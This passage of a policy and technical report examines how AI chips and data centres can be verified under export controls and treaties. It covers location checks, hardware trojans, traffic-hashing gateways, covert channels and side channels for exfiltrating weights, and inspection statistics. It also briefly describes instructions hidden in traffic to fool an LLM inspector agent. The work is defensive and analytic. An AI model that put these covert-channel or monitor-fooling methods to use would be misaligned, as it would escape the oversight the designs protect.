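in that time. This is more than the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, and even at 40% of full speed the cluster would just pass it. To keep the total below the threshold at full speed, the licence could last no longer than 11.6 days. A limit on operations would be more precise than a limit on time. An allowance of 10^21 operations per chip would cap the cluster at 10^25 however long the outage lasted, and idle chips would not use it up.

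Microsoft says that disconnected sites cannot rely on live detection, policy updates or revocation. It recommends that they verify and enforce rules locally, and postpone risky operations for which they lack acceptable evidence. A compliance rule could similarly let a disconnected chip finish its current job but not start a larger one. Investigators can also learn from missing reports. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists finding chips with suspicious location reporting as one use of location checks. One missed report will usually be a network fault, but 500 chips that stop reporting at the same time warrant a site visit.

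### Who should run the service

A split device protects against its owner only through the parts that others control, so the choice of operator for the service matters a great deal. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, favours the delay-based method for checking the location of exported chips, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It recommends that a third party certified by BIS run both the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest.

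Delay-based location checks have good support as an enforcement tool. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the report, says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner) that only these checks and physical inspections met the team's criteria of verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any of them. CSET warns that location checks have serious shortcomings, and values them mainly for generating leads and raising smugglers' costs.

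The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, defends a different arrangement under the proposed Chip Security Act. Companies would control the whole verification process and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. This would keep routine location data out of government hands and avoid building a new central institution. But a company would decide what counts as a confirmed diversion, and it might lose a customer by confirming one. This conflict of interest already exists. According to Bot Mutiny, NVIDIA told MIT Technology Review in October that governments and media had found "insignificant diversion" of its products. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A neutral operator would be useful even if the true number lay between those two positions.

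Having a third party run the service would improve it but would not fix the hardware. The landmarks would still accept any reply signed with a chip's key, and NVIDIA would still certify those keys. If chip makers chose the operator and paid its fees, it could also develop a conflict of interest, as auditors sometimes do. BIS could reduce that risk by appointing the operator itself and funding it through a charge on each exported chip.

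Centralisation would also make theft more rewarding, because a single database showing where large numbers of exported AI chips are would interest smugglers, competitors and foreign militaries. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking could create new threats while placing most of the burden on responsible companies. The burden is real, but the security risk depends partly on the design. A landmark needs only a chip's identity and response time. A separate server can hold the intended addresses and customers' names, so that someone who breaks into a landmark learns much less.

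Dividing the landmarks between operators would also make forgery harder. If one operator ran them all, a bribed employee could record a reply from Singapore as a fast reply near Rotterdam. If the rule required fast replies to two nearby landmarks run by different operators, the smuggler would have to corrupt both. If the chance of corrupting each operator were 5%, to take an illustrative figure, the chance of forgery would fall from 5% to 0.25%. CSET's proposal is therefore better than letting sellers or owners check themselves, but BIS should certify at least two operators and give each as little customer data as possible.

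## Verification when neither side trusts the other's chips

If BIS certifies two landmark operators, both still depend on the US government. An exporter might accept that, but a rival state that had signed a treaty probably would not.

In a treaty between rivals, neither side has reason to trust monitoring equipment that the other built. A monitor built by the prover could forge evidence, and one built by the verifier could spy on the prover by sending home more than its reports.

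*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a July 2026 working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers the hardest version of this problem, in which each party is a government working with all its domestic companies. The prover wants to break the rules unnoticed, for example by using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. The verifier wants to steal weights, code and training data. Cankaya assumes that both are covert adversaries, meaning that the risk of discovery deters them.

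### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip the company sold there. The US government had restricted those sales in April and allowed them again about two weeks before the summons. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, the regulator said that American AI experts had revealed mature technology for tracking NVIDIA's chips and shutting them down remotely, and it cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked NVIDIA for an explanation and "relevant proof materials".

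CTV News quoted an NVIDIA spokesperson denying that the chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. NVIDIA's longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calls such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". As a warning, it cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to decrypt messages, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. NVIDIA distinguishes such hardware controls from optional software that the customer controls.

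These are good reasons not to build a backdoor, but they are not evidence that the H20 lacks one. It is hard to see what evidence NVIDIA could have submitted. Its design files would show what it meant to build, but the regulator would still have to trust that the files were complete and the finished chips matched them.

NVIDIA's distinction has also become less clear since the company decided to make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for neoclouds outside the US.

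### Why a chip is hard to prove honest

A *hardware trojan* is a hidden, harmful change to a chip's circuits. Someone could add one at almost any stage of production. Chip designers license ready-made circuit blocks from other companies, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* quotes a specialist who sees little transparency about how secure those blocks are. A factory could alter the design it receives, or a packaging company could swap the piece of silicon inside the package. Making chips domestically does not remove the risk, because a foreign government can recruit people in a domestic factory.

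Engineers test whether a chip does what its designers intended. Finding out whether it also does something else is much harder, because a trojan can stay dormant until it receives a particular input. If that input is a 128-bit number, trying every possibility at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years.

Visually inspecting the chip may not reveal a trojan either. Manufacturers *dope* silicon with tiny amounts of other elements to control how each part of a transistor conducts. Researchers have shown that changing the doping of existing transistors can create a trojan without adding circuits or altering the layout. Cankaya describes such changes as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

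Even a small change of this kind can make keys easy to guess. If it fixes 96 of the 128 bits inside a random number generator before the generator scrambles them, the output still looks random but can take only 2^32 values, or about 4.3 billion. An attacker who tried a billion values per second would find any key made from that output in under five seconds.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines countermeasures from design through manufacturing and finds that none gives enough protection by itself. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips, and using neutral third parties to carry out checks. The third parties would have to stay neutral, and *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, presents a framework for the possibility that they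 might not.

### How far nuclear arms control got

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for three decades. An inspector can check whether an object is a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurements could reveal how the warhead works. Researchers therefore built *information barriers*, devices that analyse the measurements internally and show the inspector only a pass or a fail.

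One of these systems, CIVET, runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect completely. Another, TRIS, uses custom hardware that only analyses a compressed radiation spectrum. According to Cankaya, researchers never managed to build mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal chips. A review Cankaya quotes concluded that there was still no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

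Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, draws on the arms-control parallel and argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing anyone's secrets. An AI monitor can use the same method as an arms-control device, keeping the secret inside the device and releasing only a very short answer. But it would need different hardware, because TRIS analyses one spectrum at a time, while a monitor for a large AI data centre would have to handle gigabytes of traffic every second and sometimes re-run a language model.

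### The case for auditable chips

Supporters of auditable chips want a processor that both sides can examine. With an open design, such as the OpenTitan root of trust, experts from each country can study the circuit before anyone manufactures it. Inspectors can then choose finished chips at random and compare scans of them with the design. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* breaks this into separate problems: finding a trustworthy blueprint, inspecting the chip, and giving people who did not take part a reason to believe the result.

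A *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the customer configures after manufacture. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that a manufacturer cannot easily plan a trojan around a circuit it has never seen. Some parts of an FPGA, such as its input and output connections, are fixed and remain exposed to trojans. Military networks already use FPGAs for security.

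Designers can also assume that some backdoors will get through. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* combines analysis of the design with mechanisms that work while the chip runs, including ones that keep a backdoor from receiving its trigger. Petrie and Aarne suggest voting among processors from different makers for the guarantee processor, which would stop one bad processor from changing the answer. That processor could still leak the data it sees if it had any way to send a signal out.

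In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect guarantee processors to offer their most distinctive advantages in international governance, where no party can rely on another's word.

Cankaya recommends that researchers give this goal a much lower priority. The most capable states have enormous resources, and doping-based trojans show how inventive attackers can be. Governments are also unlikely to trust a commercial vendor to resist foreign intelligence services, let alone those of its own country. Securing a supply chain takes years even when only one country has to trust the result. The main processor is also not the only component to secure, since even the receiver that turns light from a fibre into bits contains a sophisticated signal processor.

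This argument is strong against any plan that requires both rivals to trust the same complex chip. It is weaker against FPGAs and comparisons between processors, both of which Cankaya's own system uses. In that system, each side needs to trust only its own chips, and both sides inspect a few simple optical parts.

### Recording the traffic

Cankaya's system monitors the cables around AI servers, so it can work with existing chips. The servers form an isolated group whose only links to the outside are monitored optical fibres. For a model that serves customers, the group could be a pod of a few hundred accelerators. Training would need a much larger group or taps on the far busier links between servers.

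The verifier installs a *network tap*, a device that copies traffic, on each outside link. The tap hashes each group of packets and sends the verifier only the hashes. Its circuits are fixed and it cannot distinguish a customer's prompt from a file download, so an attacker has little to exploit.

The prover receives a copy of everything the tap sends. It computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap added anything. The prover also keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, along with a *manifest* that lists what the servers were doing.

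Cankaya and colleagues give an example for the related Oxford design, which puts the tap inside a "Secure Gateway Device". Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and a model sends an answer of 120 packets followed by one of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 packets of the second. If the verifier later asks about this hash, the prover has to produce exactly those 150 packets. The hash commits the prover to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check.

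The hashes could reveal secrets if each one covered too little data. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 *tokens*, the words and word fragments it produces. If every hash covered one token in a standard format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and look up each token in a table. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a fast specialised chip could compute 5.2 × 10^20 hashes in a month. If only about 1,000 tokens are likely at each step, the chip could guess a sequence of almost seven tokens in that time, since 1,000^7 = 10^21. A sequence of ten tokens would take it around 160 million years. Covering 100 packets with each hash removes the problem.

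Storage is affordable even under pessimistic assumptions. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second in packets of 200 bytes, sends out

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 = 4 × 10^10 bytes per second,

or about 1,260 petabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues put the cost of enough hard drives at €22.5 million, less than 1% of what such a data centre costs.

### Auditing a sample

The verifier can choose some hashes at random at any later time and challenge the prover to explain them. The prover then feeds the matching traffic into an *auditing environment*, a small isolated group of computers inside its data centre, so the plaintext never leaves the building.

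Cankaya recommends using at least three sets of computers: one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The sets should have different hardware, software and suppliers. Each set checks that the traffic matches the hash, re-runs the AI work, and looks for anything the agreement forbids. The auditing environment releases a verdict only if all the sets agree.

Re-running a large model requires powerful accelerators that nobody fully trusts. Cankaya proposes putting a very simple trusted computer in charge of each accelerator. The simple computer gives the accelerator the inputs but not the output the prover claimed. A tampered accelerator therefore can't copy that output and has to do the calculation. The simple computer then compares the accelerator's output with the prover's.

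The comparison works best if the results match exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Cankaya argues that the prover can make its work exactly repeatable by recording the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has reproduced this rounding in software for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, though the program is not yet optimised for speed.

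A missing record, or one that does not match its hash, counts as a failed challenge. Other mismatches are harder to interpret because they could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. Excusing every mismatch as a malfunction makes cheating safer, but treating every one as a violation will soon make the agreement collapse. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, but doesn't specify how.

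### Splitters, diodes and re-emitted signals

An *optical splitter* divides the light from one fibre between two others. The simplest type is made of fused glass strands, which inspectors can check with a microscope. Splitters give the prover a copy of the tap's output and of the auditing environment's verdicts, so the verifier's equipment cannot add stolen data to its ordinary messages without the prover seeing it.

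A *data diode* lets signals travel in only one direction. The verifier uses one to send challenges into the auditing environment. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the other end has a receiver but no laser, so secrets cannot travel back along the challenge link. The prover can also place splitters on both sides of the diode to check that no light comes back.

A splitter copies the light, but the prover might not know what to look for in the copy. The verifier's device could hide a message in an extra wavelength or in the exact timing of its pulses. The prover therefore converts the outgoing signal into electricity and uses its own laser to send it again on a regular or randomised schedule. The *re-emitted signal* carries the same bits without the hidden variations. Since the prover could now change the bits, another splitter sends a copy of the new signal back to the verifier's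 device, which checks that the bits are unchanged.

The prover can hide messages too, for instance in the headers that direct packets through the network. One header field is the port number, which a customer's computer normally picks for each connection. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an accomplice who chose between ports 5000 and 5001 a thousand times a second could send about 10 megabytes a day into the data centre. Their gateway overwrites such fields with random numbers. To generate these, each party commits to a number without revealing it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither can choose the result.

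### Messages in the model's own answers

The gateway cannot overwrite the answers themselves, because customers need them. If the auditors cannot reproduce an answer exactly, they have to accept small differences, and the prover can choose among the acceptable versions to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues use an estimate of 0.1 hidden bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that gives

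200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10^7 bits per second,

or 40 megabits. This would be enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. It assumes that the attacker controls every answer, but the leak is so large that exact replay looks essential.

Faked hardware failures carry far less information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of this size would have about 96 genuine failures a day. If the prover could choose where to cut off an answer of 8,000 tokens, each failure would convey about 13 bits, since 2^13 = 8,192, for a total of roughly 1,250 bits a day.

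The verifier's equipment can use failures in the same way, but the prover can tolerate far fewer of them. A device in the auditing environment can block a verdict by deliberately giving a wrong result, and the verifier learns one bit from whether a verdict appears. Cankaya proposes a limit on such faults, and that limit would have to be strict. If the environment made 1,000 checks a day and the prover tolerated one daily fault, a malicious device could send about ten bits a day by choosing which check failed. At that rate, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in less than four weeks.

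### Signals that avoid the cables

All these controls fail if a server can communicate without using the monitored fibres. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the ways it could do so. The table gives some of the rates researchers have achieved.

| Path | Rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips | 100 kbit/s | Through 15 cm of concrete |
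| Ultrasound in air | 180 kbit/s | Special transducers 6 m apart |
| Vibration in steel | 17 Mbit/s | Through 63.5 mm of steel |
| Changes in a processor's power use | 1 kbit/s | Over power lines, using software alone |

MIRI does not try to stop every signal. Its target is a few kilobits per second, and at 5 kilobits per second it would take over three years to copy a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters. The physics of communication sets the limit through the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

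C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the highest possible rate in bits per second, B is the width of the available frequency range, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. To limit a 1-gigahertz range to 1 kilobit per second, the defender has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

The defender can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and can add noise with a jammer. Jamming would normally interfere with the defender's own sensors too, but the defender knows what noise it is sending and can subtract it, or pause the jammer at unpredictable moments to listen. To stop sound and electrical signals from travelling through the cooling water, MIRI suggests letting the water fall through air into a tank.

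Power cables are hard to secure because filters have to let the power through, and commercial ones usually let some low-frequency signals through as well. MIRI's figures imply that up to 4.3 megabits per second could leak through the 64 cables of an eight-rack group, almost a thousand times the target. MIRI expects jamming to reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable. It estimates that parts for the whole defence would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks, excluding guards and inspections. These estimates come from a three-week study of existing research, and nobody has tested the combined system.

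A few kilobits per second is a reasonable limit for protecting weights and preventing hidden training across several sites, but it does less to prevent hidden use of a model. One token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes at most 18 bits, so 5 kilobits per second could carry about 280 tokens per second. That rate is too low to run a large service in secret, but it could deliver a plan for a cyberattack in seconds. The verifier therefore also needs to detect hidden computation inside the group.

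### Finding hidden computation

A verifier can look for hidden work by measuring electricity use from outside the chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how much this could reveal in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, using measurements on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. A prover who matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, among other restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9%. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, that still equals the output of 5,900 GPUs. Power readings are a useful supplement to re-running the declared work, but they are weak on their own.

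Cankaya also suggests filling all the servers' memory with random data, which would leave no room for an undeclared model, and then asking for random pieces of that data. The time each reply takes could show whether the data is in the server's own memory. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell the two apart.

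None of this applies to servers at sites the verifier doesn't know about. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that a government could work with its companies to build secret data centres, so the parties would still need a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but treated it as outside the scope of the design and more political than technical.

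### The programmable part

Fixed circuits can hash packets, but the auditing environment has to reconstruct files, run models and judge what people used them for. Cankaya accepts that this gives attackers more to exploit. The verifier's computers in this environment also handle the prover's weights and customers' data, so even a leak of a few bits could matter.

Using three sets of computers helps only if they do not share a weakness. The riskiest shared component may be the *inspector agent*, a language model that reads the records and decides whether the work was allowed. A prover could hide instructions to the inspector in its traffic. If all three sets used the same model, the instructions could fool all of them, so their agreement would not show that the work was allowed.

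The simple controlling computers are easier to secure. In a related project, TrustGuard, researchers built a small device that checks an untrusted processor's work before releasing any results. Its prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware description code, few enough that mathematically proving it correct is realistic. No one is close to a comparable proof for a language model that judges human intentions.

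*Zero-knowledge proofs* might eventually replace the auditing environment. They let the prover show mathematically that a particular model produced an output without revealing the weights, so no verifier-controlled computer has to see the data. Generating the proofs is still slow. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Reproducing an accelerator's exact rounding inside such a proof is also an unsolved problem.

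### What nobody has built

Many of the individual components exist. Stock exchanges use network taps to record trades, and researchers have turned a programmable network switch into a device that scrubs packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a mid-range FPGA could hash 410 gigabits per second, more than the 320 their example cluster produces, using about 13% of its circuits.

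The complete gateway exists only as a simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second. Production software can run far faster, so the speed matters less than the lack of hardware tests. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a header-scrubbing device with its logic fixed in an FPGA, but nobody has built one. Specialists have not tried to attack the auditing environment, and its designers have not decided how to install it, power it and send instructions to it securely.

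A separate proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, is at a similar stage and sketches a plan for a prototype. Like the previous one, it records commitments to all traffic and checks a random sample of outputs, measuring how well permitted computation can predict each one. The options it considers for re-running the work are an enclosure controlled by the verifier, one controlled by the prover, and zero-knowledge proofs.

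Cankaya and colleagues think a first demonstration of the gateway would need only one AI server, an FPGA gateway and a verification server, and expect the main cost to be a few months' work by a small team of engineers. This setup would test the hashing, the cross-checks and the replay. Testing the defences against radio, sound and power-line signals would require at least one full-size group of racks and a team of attackers allowed to hide transmitters in it.

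## How much tamper resistance is enough

A skilled team with months to attack a verification system will probably get something past it. Ansari argues that such a system can still be good enough, because an owner who tampers with a handful of chips gains little, so evasion matters only at scale. He reasons that physical attacks are hard to scale because they take time and money on every chip, that they leave traces inspectors can find, and that an owner who is caught loses more than cheating brings in. If all of this is true, evidence of tampering is enough to deter cheating, and the casing doesn't have to withstand every tool.

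The last step assumes that the owner is a covert adversary, a type of attacker that Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced to cryptography in 2007. Cryptographers had mostly assumed either an attacker who follows the protocol while trying to learn secrets, or one who will do anything. The first assumption is often too optimistic, and protecting against the second kind of attacker takes a lot of computation. Aumann and Lindell designed protocols that need less computation and catch a cheater with at least a fixed probability, called the *deterrence factor*. They left open how high this factor should be, because that depends on what the cheater stands to gain and lose.

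### Evasion on a small scale

Small-scale evasion hardly matters for training large models. A hundred GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second would need more than three years to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

But some violations need far fewer chips. One compromised machine can expose a decrypted model or run a forbidden one for a small group of users. Developers can also improve an existing model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower task. Ansari cites research showing that this typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. The same hundred GPUs would finish 1% of 10^25 operations in under 12 days.

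The hidden chips don't have to be in one place either. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. A verifier therefore has to decide how many unmonitored chips would be dangerous under the rule it is checking, and revise that number as training methods improve.

### Attacks that are cheap to repeat

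Petrie notes that defenders of computer systems usually have to win every time, while an attacker has to win only once. His design reverses this by putting thousands of security blocks on a single chip, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. Requiring a separate attack on every chip makes large-scale evasion even more expensive.

An attacker who can reuse the same break on many chips avoids the expense of breaking each one separately, unless each chip has its own registered key. A registry does not help against a flaw that someone introduces at the factory, and inspectors would not detect that flaw by looking for signs of later tampering.

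Owners can also buy the same model of chip and practise opening it until the result looks untouched. If an owner ruins 100 chips worth $30,000 each while learning, the practice costs $3 million, or only $300 per chip when spread over 10,000 chips. A verifier can make this practice less useful by giving each casing a unique pattern that is hard to copy, photographing it at installation, and keeping some inspection methods secret so that the owner can't be sure what inspectors will look for.

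### How many chips to inspect

Suppose an owner has tampered with a share f of its chips, and inspectors who examine a tampered chip have a chance s of noticing. Each chip they pick at random reveals the tampering with probability sf. The chance that n chips all fail to reveal it is (1 − sf)^n, so the chance of detection is about

D = 1 − (1 − sf)^n.

If the owner has tampered with 1% of the chips, inspectors who examine 300 and recognize every tampered chip among them have a 95% chance of detecting the tampering. If they recognize only half, the chance is 78%.

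The formula does not include the size of the data centre, so a sample of 300 chips works about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000 if the tampered share is the same. But a sample of 300 quickly becomes too small as the number of tampered chips falls, as the table shows for a data centre with 10,000 chips.

| Tampered chips | Chance of detection if s = 1 | Chance of detection if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
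| 500 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% |
| 10 | 26% | 14% |
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% |

To keep the chance of detection at 95%, inspectors need to examine roughly 3/(sf) chips. If ten of the 10,000 chips have been tampered with and s = 0.5, they need to examine about 6,000. Sampling is therefore better suited to finding large-scale tampering than a single chip whose owner has extracted its key, which it is likely to miss.

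The formula also assumes that inspectors miss tampered chips independently of one another. An owner who has rehearsed the tampering would probably use one method on every chip. If there is a 50% chance that the inspectors' equipment can reveal that method at all, the chance of detection with 300 chips is half of 95%, or about 48%, instead of 78%. Examining every chip in the building would raise it only to 50%, so a second kind of inspection would help more than a larger sample.

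One such method is cross-section analysis, in which inspectors cut a chip open to look for changes inside. It destroys the chip, so a sample of 300 at $30,000 each would cost $9 million. Ansari describes a framework by Brundage and colleagues whose highest level of assurance includes destructive tests and short-notice visits. Brundage and colleagues consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

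Some attacks leave nothing for inspectors to find, such as attacks through the hypervisor or with an interposer that the owner removes before a visit. For these attacks, s is close to zero no matter how many chips the inspectors examine.

### When detection deters

The prospect of detection deters an owner if

D × P > G,

where P is the penalty and G is the gain from cheating. Suppose tampering would bring in $100 million. If D is 78%, the penalty has to exceed $128 million. If D is 3%, it has to exceed $3.3 billion. The verifier could manage with a smaller penalty if it could also take back the gain, but it can't recover a model that the owner has already trained and copied elsewhere.

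A fixed fine works badly against the largest violations. Suppose the data centre in the table has s = 0.5, a fine of $10 million and a gain of $30,000 from each tampered chip. Tampering with ten chips brings in $300,000 and carries a 14% chance of the fine. The expected fine is $1.4 million, so the owner can expect to lose money. But the expected fine can never exceed $10 million, so an owner who tampers with more than about 330 chips can expect to profit. The penalty therefore has to grow with the violation, or the verifier has to threaten to take away something more valuable, such as the owner's right to buy more chips.

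Owners can also blame apparent tampering on accidental damage. Chips crack in transit, warp in the heat and are damaged by careless repairs, and some of this damage may look like tampering. Aumann and Lindell wanted their protocols never to accuse an honest participant, but a physical inspection can't guarantee that. If 0.1% of untouched chips look suspicious, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of containing at least one. A regulator that imposed a ruinous penalty whenever it found a suspicious chip would soon punish an honest company.

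The regulator could require at least three suspicious chips before acting. That would cut the chance of a false accusation to 0.4%, but the chance of catching an owner who had tampered with 1% of the chips would fall from over 95% to 64%, even with s = 1. A better approach is to examine many more chips when one looks suspicious, and to base any penalty on the larger sample.

An owner can also explain missing chips as ordinary failures. If 1% of 10,000 chips fail each year, the verifier expects about 100 failures, and chance alone will often move the number up or down by ten. If the owner diverted another 15 chips and reported them as broken, the total would still look like chance variation. The verifier can prevent this by requiring the owner to hand over every failed chip and treating any that the owner cannot produce as diverted.

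### Heim's cautions

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote several of the main papers on governing AI through computing power, has been cautious in his claims about what hardware can do. As Ansari reports, Sastry, Heim and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". In work on cloud providers, he and his co-authors judged that a customer's workload could not yet be checked in detail without directly observing the customer's code or data, although confidential computing was getting closer to making this possible.

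Heim, Anderljung and Belfield also warned that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties, and that centralising those controls could entrench existing power imbalances. More tamper resistance is therefore not always better, because a casing that an owner can't defeat protects an abusive rule just as well as a sensible one. The stronger the casing, the more the owner needs legal limits on the authority that controls it and a way to appeal.

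Heim is also a co-author of Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which sets out six layers of verification for a treaty. Having several layers lowers the standard that each one has to meet. If six independent layers each had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it is

1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 88%.

As with a split device, a shared weakness would lower that figure.

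### Domestic regulation

A regulator checking companies in its own country needs the least from the hardware, because it can demand records, question employees, enter buildings and fine a company that has assets within its reach. Ansari finds that domestic rules can rely mainly on tools that already exist or are close to ready, such as cloud providers' billing records, checks on customers' identities and attestation. He gives hardware off-switches little role in domestic enforcement.

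The easiest evasion at this level is to divide a training run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below the reporting limit. Ansari cites a RAND calculation for the language model BLOOM, whose training took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations. A developer could in theory have presented that training as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Because this doesn't involve opening a chip, a stronger casing would not reveal it, but providers could detect it by sharing records.

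Signed firmware, prompt patches and attestation are probably enough for most domestic rules, with seals and random inspections added at the largest sites. If a mechanism still needs research, Ansari advises legislators to fund that research before mandating the mechanism, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility.

### Export control

Smuggled chips are a harder case, because they never reach the building that inspectors visit. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, mapped the routes restricted NVIDIA chips still take into China, including purchases by universities and transfers through Southeast Asia. In May 2025, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing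 the company's chips were being smuggled.

Inspectors can still find out that chips have gone if they work from sales records and not from what is on the floor. Suppose a company bought 10,000 chips and sold 500 to smugglers. If inspectors pick 100 serial numbers from the sales list and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

The owner might put false labels on other chips, so the inspectors should also have each chip sign a random number. The penalty is the weak point, because even certain detection would not have deterred a buyer that was a shell company with no assets. The seller or chip maker has more to lose, which is a reason to make it partly responsible for where the chips end up.

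Inspectors could use location checks to decide which buyers to visit first. In its September 2026 report, CSET concludes that the US could deploy these checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and that they would improve enforcement. But it also finds that the checks have shortcomings that limit their overall value and have received too little attention.

CSET considers delay-based checks more robust than inventory software, video inspections, asking owners to mail chips in, or other ways of locating a chip electronically. They also cost less than physical inspections over the long term, because they scale better to large numbers of chips. CSET recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing each chip's intended location and reporting when the chip is elsewhere, even after several resales. Otherwise, each resale would be another chance to lose track of the chip.

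The phrase "non-trivial cost" seems at odds with the IAPS estimate of less than $1 million, but the two may refer to different expenses. Software and a few dozen servers can be cheap, but sending people to investigate missing chips is expensive. If 1% of a million exported chips gave a false alarm each year, investigators would have 10,000 alarms to handle, although many would come from the same sites.

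This is a reasonable use of imperfect hardware. A smuggler who has to extract a key from each chip, or persuade someone else to do it, has higher costs and more chances of being caught than one who only has to forge a shipping document. The check works best if it directs investigators to suspicious buyers, and worst if regulators treat a correct reply as proof that a chip has not moved.

### The Chip Security Act

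The Chip Security Act would make this approach US law. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025. On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released a defence bill with new chip-tracking requirements. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote on it that week. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days.

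The bill had good prospects because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the chip measures.

The defence bill contains two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips at the level of NVIDIA's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the legislation would also require licences for remote access to AI chips. Such licences would cover a gap in location checks, since a chip in Malaysia can report its location accurately while a customer in China uses it over the internet.

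The Chip Security Act sets a flexible standard. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as the options in the draft. These options differ greatly in strength. A company's signed statement contains no technical evidence, while a location signal at least requires access to the chip's key.

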